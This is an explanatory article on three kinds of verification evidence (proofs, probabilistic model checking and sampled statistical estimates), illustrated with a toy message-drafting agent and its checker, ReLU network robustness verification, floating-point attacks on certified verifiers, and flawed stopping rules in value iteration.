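# Three grades of evidence: proof, probabilistic model checking and sampled estimates

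## One agent and three kinds of claim about it

In computer science, verification means checking whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Researchers developed the main methods for circuits, communication protocols and ordinary software. They now also apply them to language models, which generate text, and to agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as answering e-mail. These methods produce three kinds of evidence. A proof establishes that a requirement holds every time the system runs. Probabilistic model checking computes the likelihood of a failure from a mathematical model of the system. Statistical model checking estimates that likelihood from a limited number of random runs. A developer who announces that an agent has been "verified" may have any of these kinds of evidence, and they support quite different conclusions.

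### The agent and its model

Suppose an agent drafts a message, a checker examines it, and the agent sends it if it passes. Each draft is bad with probability 0.1. The checker passes every good draft. It rejects a bad draft with probability 0.99 and passes it with probability 0.01. After a rejection, the agent goes back to drafting. It stops once it has sent a message.

Reasoning about this agent requires a list of the states it can be in, and five are enough. A state describes the system at one moment, including everything that affects what may happen next.

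| State | Possible next states, with probabilities |
|---|---|
| Drafting | Good draft at the checker (0.9); bad draft at the checker (0.1) |
| Good draft at the checker | Good message sent (1) |
| Bad draft at the checker | Drafting (0.99); bad message sent (0.01) |
| Good message sent | None; the agent has stopped |
| Bad message sent | None; the agent has stopped |

This table is a Markov chain, a model that consists of states and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, define it in essence as a finite set of states, one of them the starting state, together with a rule that gives each state a probability distribution over its successors. (To fit an agent that stops into this definition, one lets each final state lead back to itself with probability 1.)

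Treating the probability as "fixed" is a substantial assumption, and a real agent may not satisfy it. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that in a Markov model, the chance of moving to a given state depends only on the present state, not on the history of the execution. So the agent's fifth draft has the same 0.1 probability of being bad as its first, regardless of earlier rejections.

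A run is one complete execution of the system, from its start to its end or to a time limit. In the chain, a run is a path through the states in which every step has a probability above zero. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The most likely run goes from drafting to a good draft to a good message sent, with probability 0.9. A run with one rejected draft followed by a good one has probability 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.0891. On the shortest run that ends badly, the first draft is bad and the checker misses it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. Infinitely many other runs end badly, because the checker may reject any number of bad drafts before it misses one.

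A property is a precise statement that each run either satisfies or violates. For example, "the run never enters the state *bad message sent*" is a property, because anyone who can see the full path can check it. "The agent writes good messages" is too vague to be one. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, make this exact by labeling every state with the basic facts that hold there. A property then combines these labels with words about time, such as "always", "next" or "until".

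### The three claims

Here are three things one might assert about the agent.

1. On every run, the agent sends nothing unchecked.
2. In this model, the probability that the agent ever sends a bad message is exactly 1/901, about 0.00111.
3. After *n* simulated runs, an interval computed from them contains that probability, at a stated confidence level.

The every-run claim has no number in it. In their essay *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, the three founders of model checking, write the general form of such a claim as AG ¬bad, where A means "on all futures", G means "always" and ¬ means "not". "Bad" stands for whatever must not happen, which here is sending a message that hasn't passed the checker, even if the message itself is perfectly good. The table confirms the claim, since no row leads straight from drafting to a sent message.

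The probabilities played no part in this. If the checker missed half of all bad drafts, the agent would still send nothing unchecked. The claim therefore gives no assurance about the quality of the messages the agent sends. An every-run claim that the agent never sends a bad message would be better, but it is false, because a bad first draft can slip past the checker. Such a run is rare, but one is enough to refute an every-run claim. This is why the first claim in the list concerns the route a message takes, while the other two concern bad messages.

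The agent eventually sends a message with probability 1, but not on every run in the chain. On one run, it writes bad drafts forever and the checker rejects them all. The chance of *k* rejections in a row is 0.099 to the power *k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so this endless run has probability zero. The difference is harmless for most practical purposes, but a claim about every run must hold on every path that exists, including paths with probability zero.

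The claim about 1/901 has a different shape. It contains one probability, and that probability belongs to the whole collection of runs, since a single run either ends badly or does not. The quantity is a reachability probability: the probability that a run ever enters a given set of states, here the set whose only member is *bad message sent*. Written out, the claim is

P(the run ever reaches *bad message sent*) = 1/901,

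a figure that comes from adding up the probabilities of all the runs that end badly. In practice people often want only a comparison with some threshold, for example that the probability is at most 0.002. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for the software tool Storm, describe both uses. The tool can answer yes or no to a threshold question, or it can return the probability itself "up to some precision guarantee". That qualification matters for large models, where a tool may report a decimal with a margin. For five states one can have the exact fraction.

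The claim cannot be wrong through bad luck, because the calculation is deterministic even though the agent's behaviour is random. Anyone who repeats the calculation correctly on the same table will get 1/901.

With the interval, luck comes in a second time. Somebody simulates the agent *n* times, counts the runs that end in a bad message, and derives from the count a range of plausible values for the probability. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, write the guarantee that they want from such a procedure as

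Prob[ |A − μ| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here μ is the true probability (1/901 for the message-sending agent), A is the estimate, ε is the margin around the estimate, and δ is the largest chance of error that the user will tolerate. The interval from A − ε to A + ε bounds how often the agent misbehaves, while δ bounds how often the sampling procedure produces an interval that does not contain μ. Younes and Simmons made the same distinction when they called their method "probabilistic in two senses".

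The confidence level is 1 − δ, commonly 0.95. It describes the procedure over many repetitions: if a hundred teams each simulated the agent *n* times and each computed a 95% interval by a sound method, one would expect about 95 or more of the intervals to contain 1/901. The other teams would have done nothing wrong, and nothing in their data need give them away. ("Sound" has a definite meaning here. For Budde and colleagues a statistical method is sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the confidence level promises, whatever the true value happens to be.)

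The two quantities do not trade off in any simple way, as the settings in Hérault and colleagues' experiments show. They used ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a chance of error of one in ten billion. Suppose someone applied those settings to the message-sending agent and got an estimate of 0.001. They could conclude that the probability of a bad message is between 0 and 0.011. This is about as certain as a statistical claim gets, but it does not distinguish this agent from one that never sends a bad message, or from one that sends them nine times as often.

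A sampled claim can also be a yes-or-no verdict. Younes and Simmons test whether a probability lies on the right side of a threshold, and let the user set two error rates: α, the largest acceptable chance of rejecting a true statement, and β, the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false one. Both limits hold only if the true probability is not too close to the threshold. This verdict looks just like one from an exact calculation, so the reader has to ask for α and β to tell the difference.

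### Relative to a model and a property

Strictly, the three claims are about the five-row table, not about an agent that sends real e-mail. The system is what runs: a language model, its prompts, the checking program and a mail server. The model is a mathematical description of that system. Katoen (2007) warns in *Introduction*, the first lecture of a model-checking course, that any verification that uses a model is "only as good as the model of the system".

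Making a model means deciding what to leave out. Volk and colleagues illustrate this with a cooperative children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit from some trees before a raven arrives. Their model omits the number of players, because the players win or lose together, and the basket, because only the fruit still on the trees affects who wins. Readers can confirm from the game's rule book that both omissions are safe, but language models have no such rule book.

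In the lecture by Emerson and colleagues, Sifakis asks for a faithful model, meaning one tied to the system by a checkable relation, so that whatever one verifies of the model also holds for the system. In 2009 he thought such models were fairly easy to build for hardware, because engineers can generate them from the circuit description. He thought software was harder, and that nobody knew how to model software and hardware together faithfully at the same level of detail.

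The real message-sending agent might not behave as its table describes. For example, it might have a recovery routine that, after a crash, sends whatever draft is waiting without calling the checker. The every-run claim would then be true of the table but false of the program. Or the agent might respond to a rejection by submitting the same bad draft again instead of writing a new one. The checker has a 1% chance of missing it each time, so the draft eventually gets through. Every bad first draft then leads to a bad message, and the probability of a bad message is 0.1, about ninety times the figure of 1/901. The arithmetic behind 1/901 would still be correct, but whoever drew up the table assumed that each draft is independent of the last, and that assumption would be false. The every-run claim would still hold in this second case because it doesn't depend on the probabilities.

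The interval has the same faults if the runs come from the table, but the runs can come from the real agent instead. Katoen distinguishes simulation, which runs a model, from testing, which runs the real system. The statistics work for either as long as the runs are random draws from the behaviour being studied. Younes and Simmons require only that one can generate sample executions. An interval from runs of the real agent would reflect the repeated drafts, but it would be relative to the conditions under which the testers ran the agent.

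Specifying the property takes as much care as building the model. In the claim about 1/901, "ever" means "before this message is finished", because a run ends when one message goes out. If an agent handles a thousand messages in independent runs, the probability that it sends at least one bad message is about 0.67. A time limit also changes the probability of a bad message. If the agent gives up after its first draft, the probability is 0.001; if it gives up after its second, it is 0.001099. Budde and colleagues therefore treat reachability with and without a step limit as separate properties.

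A draft labelled "checked" has gone through the checker, but the checker may be unreliable. The label "bad" covers only what its author thought to include. If it is defined as "reveals a password", a libellous message counts as good. A model checker does not detect missing requirements. Sifakis observes that one can test automatically whether a set of requirements is consistent, but that there is no agreement on what it means for the set to be complete.

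### Where the methods came from

Proofs about programs are the oldest of the three kinds of evidence. In the 1960s researchers began to construct them by hand from axioms and rules of inference, and as Emerson and colleagues recall, even a short program might need a long proof. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until", to reason about programs that run concurrently. Model checking was meant to replace handwritten proofs by having a computer search all the states of a finite model. Clarke and Lerda, in *Model Checking*, credit it to a 1981 paper by Clarke and Emerson and, independently, to a 1982 paper by Queille and Sifakis. Emerson remembers the early response as mostly confusion and disinterest. For the every-run claim, a completed search is as strong as a proof because it covers every run of the model.

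The probabilistic form is almost as old. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), the first algorithms date from the 1980s and were meant to verify programs that make random choices, which had proved difficult when several processes run at once. The field took its present shape in the 1990s. In the middle of that decade, researchers introduced PCTL, a temporal logic that can express conditions such as "with probability at least 0.99", first for Markov chains and then for models that also contain open choices. CSL, a counterpart for continuous time, followed a few years later. Tools such as PRISM and Storm grew out of this work.

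Statistical model checking dates from about 2002, when Younes and Simmons published their procedure. Hérault and colleagues followed in 2004, though two members of that group, Lassaigne and Peyronnet (2008), date the start of their own work to 2001. Younes and Simmons wanted to handle systems with timing too complex for any practical numerical method, while Hérault and colleagues had Markov chains that were too large to store. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that biology later increased interest in the approach, because models of chemical reactions in cells suit simulation well. The statistics were mostly old. Legay and Delahaye make this point about the basic tests, and they ask whether computer scientists' contribution should be practical rather than theoretical.

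## Proving that a property holds on every run

The message-sending agent has infinitely many runs, so testing cannot cover them all. We can still prove that something holds on every run of the model, either by having a computer search all the states the agent can reach or by induction, which does not require listing the states.

### Searching the reachable states

A search works because a system with infinitely many runs may have only a few states. The computer lists the initial state, adds every state that one step can lead to, and does the same for each new state until it finds no more. The list then contains every state that any run can reach. If it contains no bad state, no run ever enters one.

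To check that the agent sends nothing unchecked, the states must record whether the checker has passed the current draft. The five-row table leaves this out, so suppose the agent's program keeps a flag called *passed*, and that approving a draft and sending it are separate steps. The program has four rules:

- From *drafting*, the agent gives the checker a new draft and sets *passed* to no.
- From *checking*, after a rejection, the agent goes back to *drafting*.
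- From *checking*, after an approval, the agent sets *passed* to yes and moves to *ready*.
- From *ready*, the agent sends the message and stops in *sent*.

It starts in *drafting* with *passed* set to no. The rules don't depend on whether a draft is good or bad. This simplification is safe because it only adds runs, such as ones where the checker rejects a good draft, and a proof that covers the extra runs as well still covers the original ones.

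Four places and two flag values make eight combinations. The search reaches only four: *drafting* and *checking* with the flag at no, and *ready* and *sent* with the flag at yes. It never reaches the forbidden state, *sent* with the flag at no, so the claim holds on every run.

Real programs are much larger. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of conceivable states, so thirty such variables give more than a billion. If the program also counts its rejected drafts with no upper limit, there are infinitely many states and the search never ends.

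### Proof by invariant

Induction can cope with both problems. One looks for a statement about states that meets three conditions, which *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) names as follows:

- Initiation: the statement is true in every initial state.
- Consecution: if the statement is true before a step, it is true after the step.
- Safety: the statement is false in every bad state.

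A statement that meets all three is a safe inductive invariant. It is true at the start of any run and stays true after every step, so it is true in every state the agent can reach, and none of those states can be bad.

For the agent, the natural candidate is the property itself, "in *sent*, the flag is yes". This is true of every reachable state but fails consecution. In the state *ready* with the flag at no, the candidate holds because the agent hasn't sent anything, yet the next step leads to *sent* with the flag at no. The agent can never be in *ready* with the flag at no, but the candidate does not exclude that state.

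The remedy is to prove something stronger: "in *ready* and in *sent*, the flag is yes". The agent starts in *drafting*, so initiation holds. A step into *drafting* or *checking* cannot make the statement false, because the statement concerns neither place. The only step into *ready* sets the flag to yes. The only step into *sent* comes from *ready*, where the flag is already yes, and the step leaves it alone. So consecution holds, and safety is immediate. This proves that the agent never sends an unchecked message. (The term for such an addition, in *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010), is an inductive strengthening.)

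The argument does not depend on how many drafts the agent has written, so it still holds if the program counts rejections without limit. It would also show the flaw in the crash-recovery routine described earlier if the model included that routine, because the routine adds a step from *checking*, with the flag at no, directly to *sent*, and consecution fails at that step.

*Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition* (2024) describes inductive invariants as the standard technique for protocols that run on several computers at once. One of its example properties is that no two machines ever decide on conflicting values. The hard part is finding the invariant. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) notes that if a system is safe and can be described with finitely many yes-or-no variables, an invariant always exists, because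 the set of reachable states is one. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) points out that in most richer settings the existence of an invariant is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether one exists. A failed search for an invariant therefore does not show that a system is unsafe.

### One counterexample is enough

In the original table, the claim that the agent never sends a bad message has a short counterexample, which is a run that refutes the claim. The run goes from *drafting* to *bad draft at the checker* to *bad message sent*, and it has probability 0.001.

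The refutation does not depend on that figure. The same three states would refute the claim even if the checker missed only one bad draft in a trillion. The verdict would change only if the checker could never miss a bad draft. Deciding how much to worry about the run, however, does require a probability.

If a claim of the form "the system never enters a bad state" is false, some finite run reaches a bad state. Anyone can replay that run step by step, without trusting the program that found it. If the program reports only that the claim holds, there is nothing comparable to replay.

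### Every run and probability one

The claim that the agent eventually stops fails only on the endless run of rejected drafts, which has probability zero. The model checker PRISM has separate notation for checking whether a property holds on every path and whether it holds with probability one. A user writes A [ F "sent" ] to check whether the agent eventually sends a message on all paths, and P>=1 [ F "sent" ] to check whether it does so with probability one. PRISM's *Non-probabilistic Properties* describes the A operator. For the message-sending agent, the first property is false and the second is true.

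The two answers differ only for some properties, because of how one assigns probabilities to infinite runs. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) sets out the construction. The first step is to give the set of all runs with a given finite beginning a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of the steps in that beginning.

In a Markov chain, "never enters a bad state" holds on every run exactly when it holds with probability one. If some run enters a bad state, it does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the probability of entering a bad state is positive. The two conditions can differ only for properties whose violation takes infinitely many steps, such as "eventually stops".

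A claim that a property holds with probability one also depends on the model's assumptions in a way that an every-run claim does not. If the checker in the earlier example always gives the same verdict on the same text, an agent that resubmits rejected drafts unchanged will resubmit a rejected bad first draft forever. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.099. The same endless run was possible under the earlier assumptions, but its probability was zero.

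A proof can also establish a claim about probability. Suppose the agent gives up after ten drafts. Any particular draft leads to a bad message with probability at most 0.001, so the chance of a bad message over ten drafts is at most 0.01. This bound is a theorem about the model. The guarantee behind a sampled interval is also a theorem, but it is about the sampling procedure rather than any one interval. A claim is proved when it follows from the model, regardless of which runs happen to occur.

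### Neural networks: bounding a whole region of inputs

For an ordinary neural network, a run is a single pass from input to output, and "every run" means a pass on every input in some region. The region usually contains too many inputs to try one by one. A typical property is robustness, which means no sufficiently small change to an input, such as an image, changes the class the network assigns to it.

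Many of these networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. The rest of the computation consists of adding numbers and multiplying them by fixed weights. Here is a network with two ReLUs, whose input *x* lies between −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = h₁ − h₂.

The claim to prove is that the output *y* never exceeds 0.6.

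Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. It tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so *y* is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is true but too loose, because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single *x* produces both.

Linear relaxation keeps track of *x* by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. On this range, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never below (x − 0.5)/2. Subtracting gives

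y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

That is closer, but still above 0.6. (Any slope from 0 to 1 would have given a valid lower line for h₂. A slope of ½ gives the best bound here.)

The next step, called branching, splits the problem according to whether h₁ is active. If *x* is at most 0, both ReLUs return 0, so *y* is 0. If *x* is at least 0, h₁ is exactly *x*. The lower bound for h₂ is now the line x − 0.5, so *y* is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. *y* stays below 0.6 in both cases, which proves the claim for every *x* in the range. The input 0.5 would refute the stronger claim that *y* never exceeds 0.4.

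In the worst case, each ReLU doubles the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all of them. Earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The Reluplex program handled 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, built as a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Often, after the program had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

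Checking one property took about 110 hours in total on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the counterexamples had exposed a fault in the property.

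### What the tools can handle now

Developers of these tools compete every year in VNN-COMP. The 2025 round had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 round had 11 teams and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The best tools again combined linear bounds with branching. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

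| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What the tools had to decide | Settled by the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Whether the advice to an aircraft is right throughout a region | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Whether a sentence and its rewordings get the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Whether changes to pixels can alter an image's class | 18 of 18 |
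| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | The same | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu problems that once took Reluplex days now have a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved them all.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner had less trouble with the 138-million-parameter network than with transformers that had under 80,000 parameters, partly because some of the larger network's problems let only a single pixel vary. The transformers use more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the people who proposed the transformer benchmark had removed the problems that a basic method could solve.

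The safeNLP problems come closest to language, but the network is a small classifier with 128 hidden units. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers a box in the space of those numbers. The proof does not cover the language model or show that every rewording of a sentence falls inside the box.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the overall winner. This may be a real advance, but the result is hard to interpret because, under the competition's rules, a tool loses points for a verdict of "holds" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. This benchmark had very few counterexamples to find because its proposers had filtered out the problems where an attack succeeded, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers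 wrong.

### What a proof leaves to trust

ACT's score raises the question of how a verifier's answers are checked. VNN-COMP does not yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. For now, some benchmarks contain planted counterexamples that are hard to find, which can expose a tool that wrongly answers "holds". Across the main track, the organisers marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers wrong and 94 of those from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They marked none wrong for Vibecheck, the runner-up, even though its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

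A proof assistant accepts a proof only after checking every step, which reduces what a user has to trust but doesn't eliminate it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, proved the theory behind a robustness checker using a proof assistant called Rocq. The proof assumes some standard facts about matrices as axioms, and the checker itself is separate, unverified Python code. A user has to trust Rocq and the axioms, and also trust that the code matches the theory.

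We also have to trust the translation into logic. In the message-sending agent, the proof concerns a flag called *passed*. If the real program adds a paragraph after the check and leaves the flag set to yes, the proof is still correct, but the agent sends text that differs from what was checked. Present evidence suggests that using a language model for the translation is risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of work on verifying agents (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations from English into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Other kinds of requirement may be easier to translate.

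The last gap is that most proofs about neural networks treat the weights and activations as real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so they round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Rounding also affects the tools that compute probabilities.

Murray showed how rounding errors can defeat a proof. An earlier team had built a robustness checker, formally verified it, and made it calculate with exact fractions so that the checker had no rounding errors. Murray took a network that reads handwritten digits, added one million to the value of every unit in its last hidden layer, and made the output layer subtract the effect again. With real numbers, the two changes almost exactly cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near one million are a sixteenth apart, so the large values introduce large rounding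 errors that remain after the subtraction.

The altered network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, against 98.40% before. The checker certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images as robust. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network, when actually run, put in a different class. The search was incomplete, so there may be more.

Murray had deliberately altered these weights. In the original network, the same search found no such failure at the standard distance, only at distances of around a millionth or less, which are far too small to matter in practice. But networks with unaltered weights can fail too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, left the weights alone and dimmed test images until a verifier only just accepted them as robust. They then searched for a nearby image that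 the running network would misclassify, and succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts.

Better rounding inside the verifier does not solve this, because the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions, and that order varies with the hardware and software. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden units that respond to the order or the precision of the arithmetic. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. Every verifier they tried missed this behavior in at least one of the networks.

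The available remedies tie the proof to a particular way of running the network. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are safe if the network always does its additions in one known order and the verifier uses the same order. Murray instead calculates how far rounding could shift the outputs and certifies an image only if its margin is large enough to cover that shift as well. The revised checker rejects every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted.

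## Computing a probability from the whole model

A single counterexample shows that the message-sending agent can send a bad message. The probability that it does is a sum over infinitely many runs, but solving one short equation gives the total.

### One equation per state

Let *h* be the probability that the agent, starting from *drafting*, ever sends a bad message. Good drafts always lead to good messages, so only a bad draft can contribute, and the agent writes one with probability 0.1. With probability 0.01 the checker misses it and the agent fails. With probability 0.99 the checker rejects it and the agent is back in *drafting*, where its chance of failing is *h* again, because the past makes no difference in a Markov chain. So

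h = 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99h) = 0.001 + 0.099h.

Subtracting 0.099h from both sides gives 0.901h = 0.001, so h = 1/901, or about 0.00111. As a rough check, the agent writes 1/0.901 drafts on average, about 1.11, and each draft has a 0.001 chance of going out as a bad message, which also gives about 0.00111.

The same reasoning works for any Markov chain and any set of target states. Write x(s) for the probability of ever reaching the target from state s. Then

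- x(s) = 1 if s is a target state;
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to the target;
- otherwise, x(s) is the average of x over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

For the state *bad draft at the checker*, the last rule gives 0.01 + 0.99h, which is 10/901.

The equations need the rule that states with no path to the target have probability 0. A final state leads back to itself with probability 1, so for *good message sent* the averaging rule gives only x = x, which is true of any number. Without the rule, giving all five states the value 1 would satisfy every equation. The true probabilities are always the smallest solution, and setting the states that cannot reach the target to 0 makes that solution the only one. A search backwards from the target identifies these states without any arithmetic.

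Gaussian elimination, the school method of removing one unknown at a time, solves such equations exactly. However, according to *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the work grows with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states take about a thousand times as long. Elimination also uses more memory. In a large model, almost all entries in the table of probabilities are zero, and tools save space by not storing them. Wimmer, Kortus and colleagues point out in *The Demand for Reliability in Probabilistic Verification* that elimination replaces zeros with nonzero values, which must be stored. Most tools therefore approximate the solution.

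### Approaching the answer from both sides

The usual approximation method is value iteration. It starts with the value 1 for target states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations. If each repetition covers a whole round of drafting and checking, the value for *drafting* runs 0, 0.001, 0.001099, 0.001108801 and so on. After *k* rounds, the value is the probability that the agent sends a bad message within its first *k* drafts. The values therefore never exceed 1/901 and get arbitrarily close to it, but the values alone don't show how close they are.

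Interval iteration adds a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases: 1, 0.1, 0.0109, 0.00208. After *k* rounds, this upper value is the probability that the agent either has sent a bad message or is still drafting, so every unfinished run is treated as a failure. The true probability lies between the two sequences.

| Drafts so far | Lower value | Upper value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
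| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.001099 | 0.0109 | 0.0098 |
| 3 | 0.0011088 | 0.002079 | 0.00097 |
| 4 | 0.0011098 | 0.001206 | 0.000096 |

Each round multiplies the gap by 0.099, the probability that the agent has to draft again. After six rounds the gap is below one in a million, and the computation can stop with a known margin of error.

The precision needed depends on how rare the failure is. Volk and colleagues give Storm's default precision as 10⁻⁶, which is about a thousandth of 1/901 and so is more than enough for a probability of that size. For a failure with probability 10⁻⁸, an absolute margin of 10⁻⁶ would be useless, and the margin needs to be relative to the result.

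The upper sequence also shows why the hopeless states need their own rule. If *good message sent* started at 1, its equation would keep it there, and the upper value for *drafting* would stay at 1 however long the program ran.

### When somebody else makes some of the choices

So far every step has had a probability. Now suppose there are two checkers, one that misses 1% of bad drafts and one that misses 5%, and an unknown party, perhaps an administrator or a scheduling program, picks which one examines each draft. The choice may change from draft to draft and may depend on everything that has happened so far.

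Nobody knows a probability for the pick, so the table becomes a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain in which some steps are choices with no probability attached. Researchers call this nondeterminism, and they call a rule for making the choices a strategy, policy or scheduler. Fixing a strategy turns the model back into a Markov chain with a single failure probability.

If the party always picks the better checker, the probability is 1/901, as before. If it always picks the worse one, the equation becomes h = 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95h), which gives 1/181, or about 0.0055. If it uses the better checker for the first draft and the worse one from then on, the probability is about 0.0015. No strategy gives a probability below 1/901 or above 1/181, so the model's answer is that range.

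This range looks like a confidence interval but has nothing to do with sampling. Both ends are exact, and no value in between is more likely than any other. One might be tempted to assume that the party tosses a fair coin for each draft, which would make the probability 1/301. But the model doesn't contain a coin. (For the same reason, nobody can simulate such a model without first deciding how to make the choices.)

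Which end of the range matters depends on who controls the choices. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) explains that a planner who controls them looks for the strategy with the best result, while verification normally treats them as an adversary's moves. A safety claim must then hold under the worst strategy. The claim "the probability of a bad message is at most 0.002" is true with the better checker alone but false of the model with two checkers, because 1/181 is larger than 0.002.

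To compute the worst end, one takes the maximum wherever there is a choice:

h = 0.1 × max(0.01 + 0.99h, 0.05 + 0.95h).

Here the second expression is always larger when h is below 1, so the worst strategy is obvious, but in a large model it usually isn't. The search can ignore strategies with memory, because for reachability probabilities there is always a worst strategy that makes the same choice each time it is in a given state. That leaves a finite number of candidates, though a large model usually has far too many to try one by one.

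Both kinds of iteration still work with the maximum in place. An alternative is policy iteration, which improves one strategy at a time. If it starts with the better checker, solving the equations gives 1/901 for *drafting*. It then tests whether a different choice would raise any value. For a bad draft at the checker, the better checker gives about 0.011 and the worse one about 0.051, so it switches to the worse checker, solves again and gets 1/181. It stops there because no further switch raises any value. The result is exact if the program does the arithmetic in exact fractions.

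In Storm, a user can ask for the worst case by typing Pmax=? [F "bad"]. The tool can also return the strategy that produces this maximum, which is often as useful as the number because it shows which choices make the system dangerous. Volk and colleagues' tutorial includes a fruit-picking game that the players want to win, so there the maximum is the best case. They computed it with value iteration, policy iteration and a third method, and the three results were all about 0.63136, within a millionth of one another.

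Open choices can also keep the upper sequence from falling to the true maximum. Suppose the party may pass a draft back and forth between the two checkers' queues without anyone examining it. Each queue's value is then at least as large as the other's, so if both start at 1, both stay at 1, even though a draft that only circulates never leads to a bad message. A group of states that a strategy can stay inside forever is called an end component, and a program has to merge each one into a single state before it starts interval iteration for a maximum.

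### A stopping rule that measured the wrong thing

For roughly a decade, probabilistic model checkers used value iteration from below and stopped when two successive values differed by less than some small threshold. This rule does not bound the error, because a slowly converging sequence can change by less than the threshold at a step while it is still far from its limit.

To see the problem, suppose the message-sending agent first waits for work. It checks its mailbox once a second, and each time there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it finds something to answer. It will find something eventually, so the probability that it ever sends a bad message is still 1/901, but the value of the waiting state rises by only about 0.00000001 per step. After eight steps, no value in the model is changing by more than a millionth, so a program with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ stops and returns about 0.00000006,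 which is more than 17,000 times too small. If the program tests relative changes instead, it runs much longer, but its answer is still about 9% too low.

Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that the stopping rule does not bound the error. Hartmanns and Kaminski write that in general the threshold has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the distance between the reported and the true value. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small example. In its model, a run eventually reaches a fork where it goes to the target with probability 0.3, goes to a dead end with probability 0.1, and otherwise continues. The correct probability of reaching the target is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. PRISM and Storm, two leading tools, both returned 0.7248 with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and 0.7497 with a threshold of 10⁻⁸.

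These figures suggest that each step closed only about one 25,000th of the remaining gap. At that rate, the change per step drops below a millionth while the gap is still about 0.025, and a threshold a hundred times smaller leaves a gap a hundred times smaller. A user who saw only the output 0.7248 and the setting 10⁻⁶ would have had no reason to suspect an error in the second decimal place. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the error, since both used the same rule.

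Hartmanns and Kaminski say that on most case studies value iteration converged quickly enough for the reported value to be as accurate as users assumed. Researchers first noticed the fault on models built to provoke it, and later found that it also affected benchmarks and real case studies. Most of the older results are therefore probably fine, but users can't tell which ones from the output alone.

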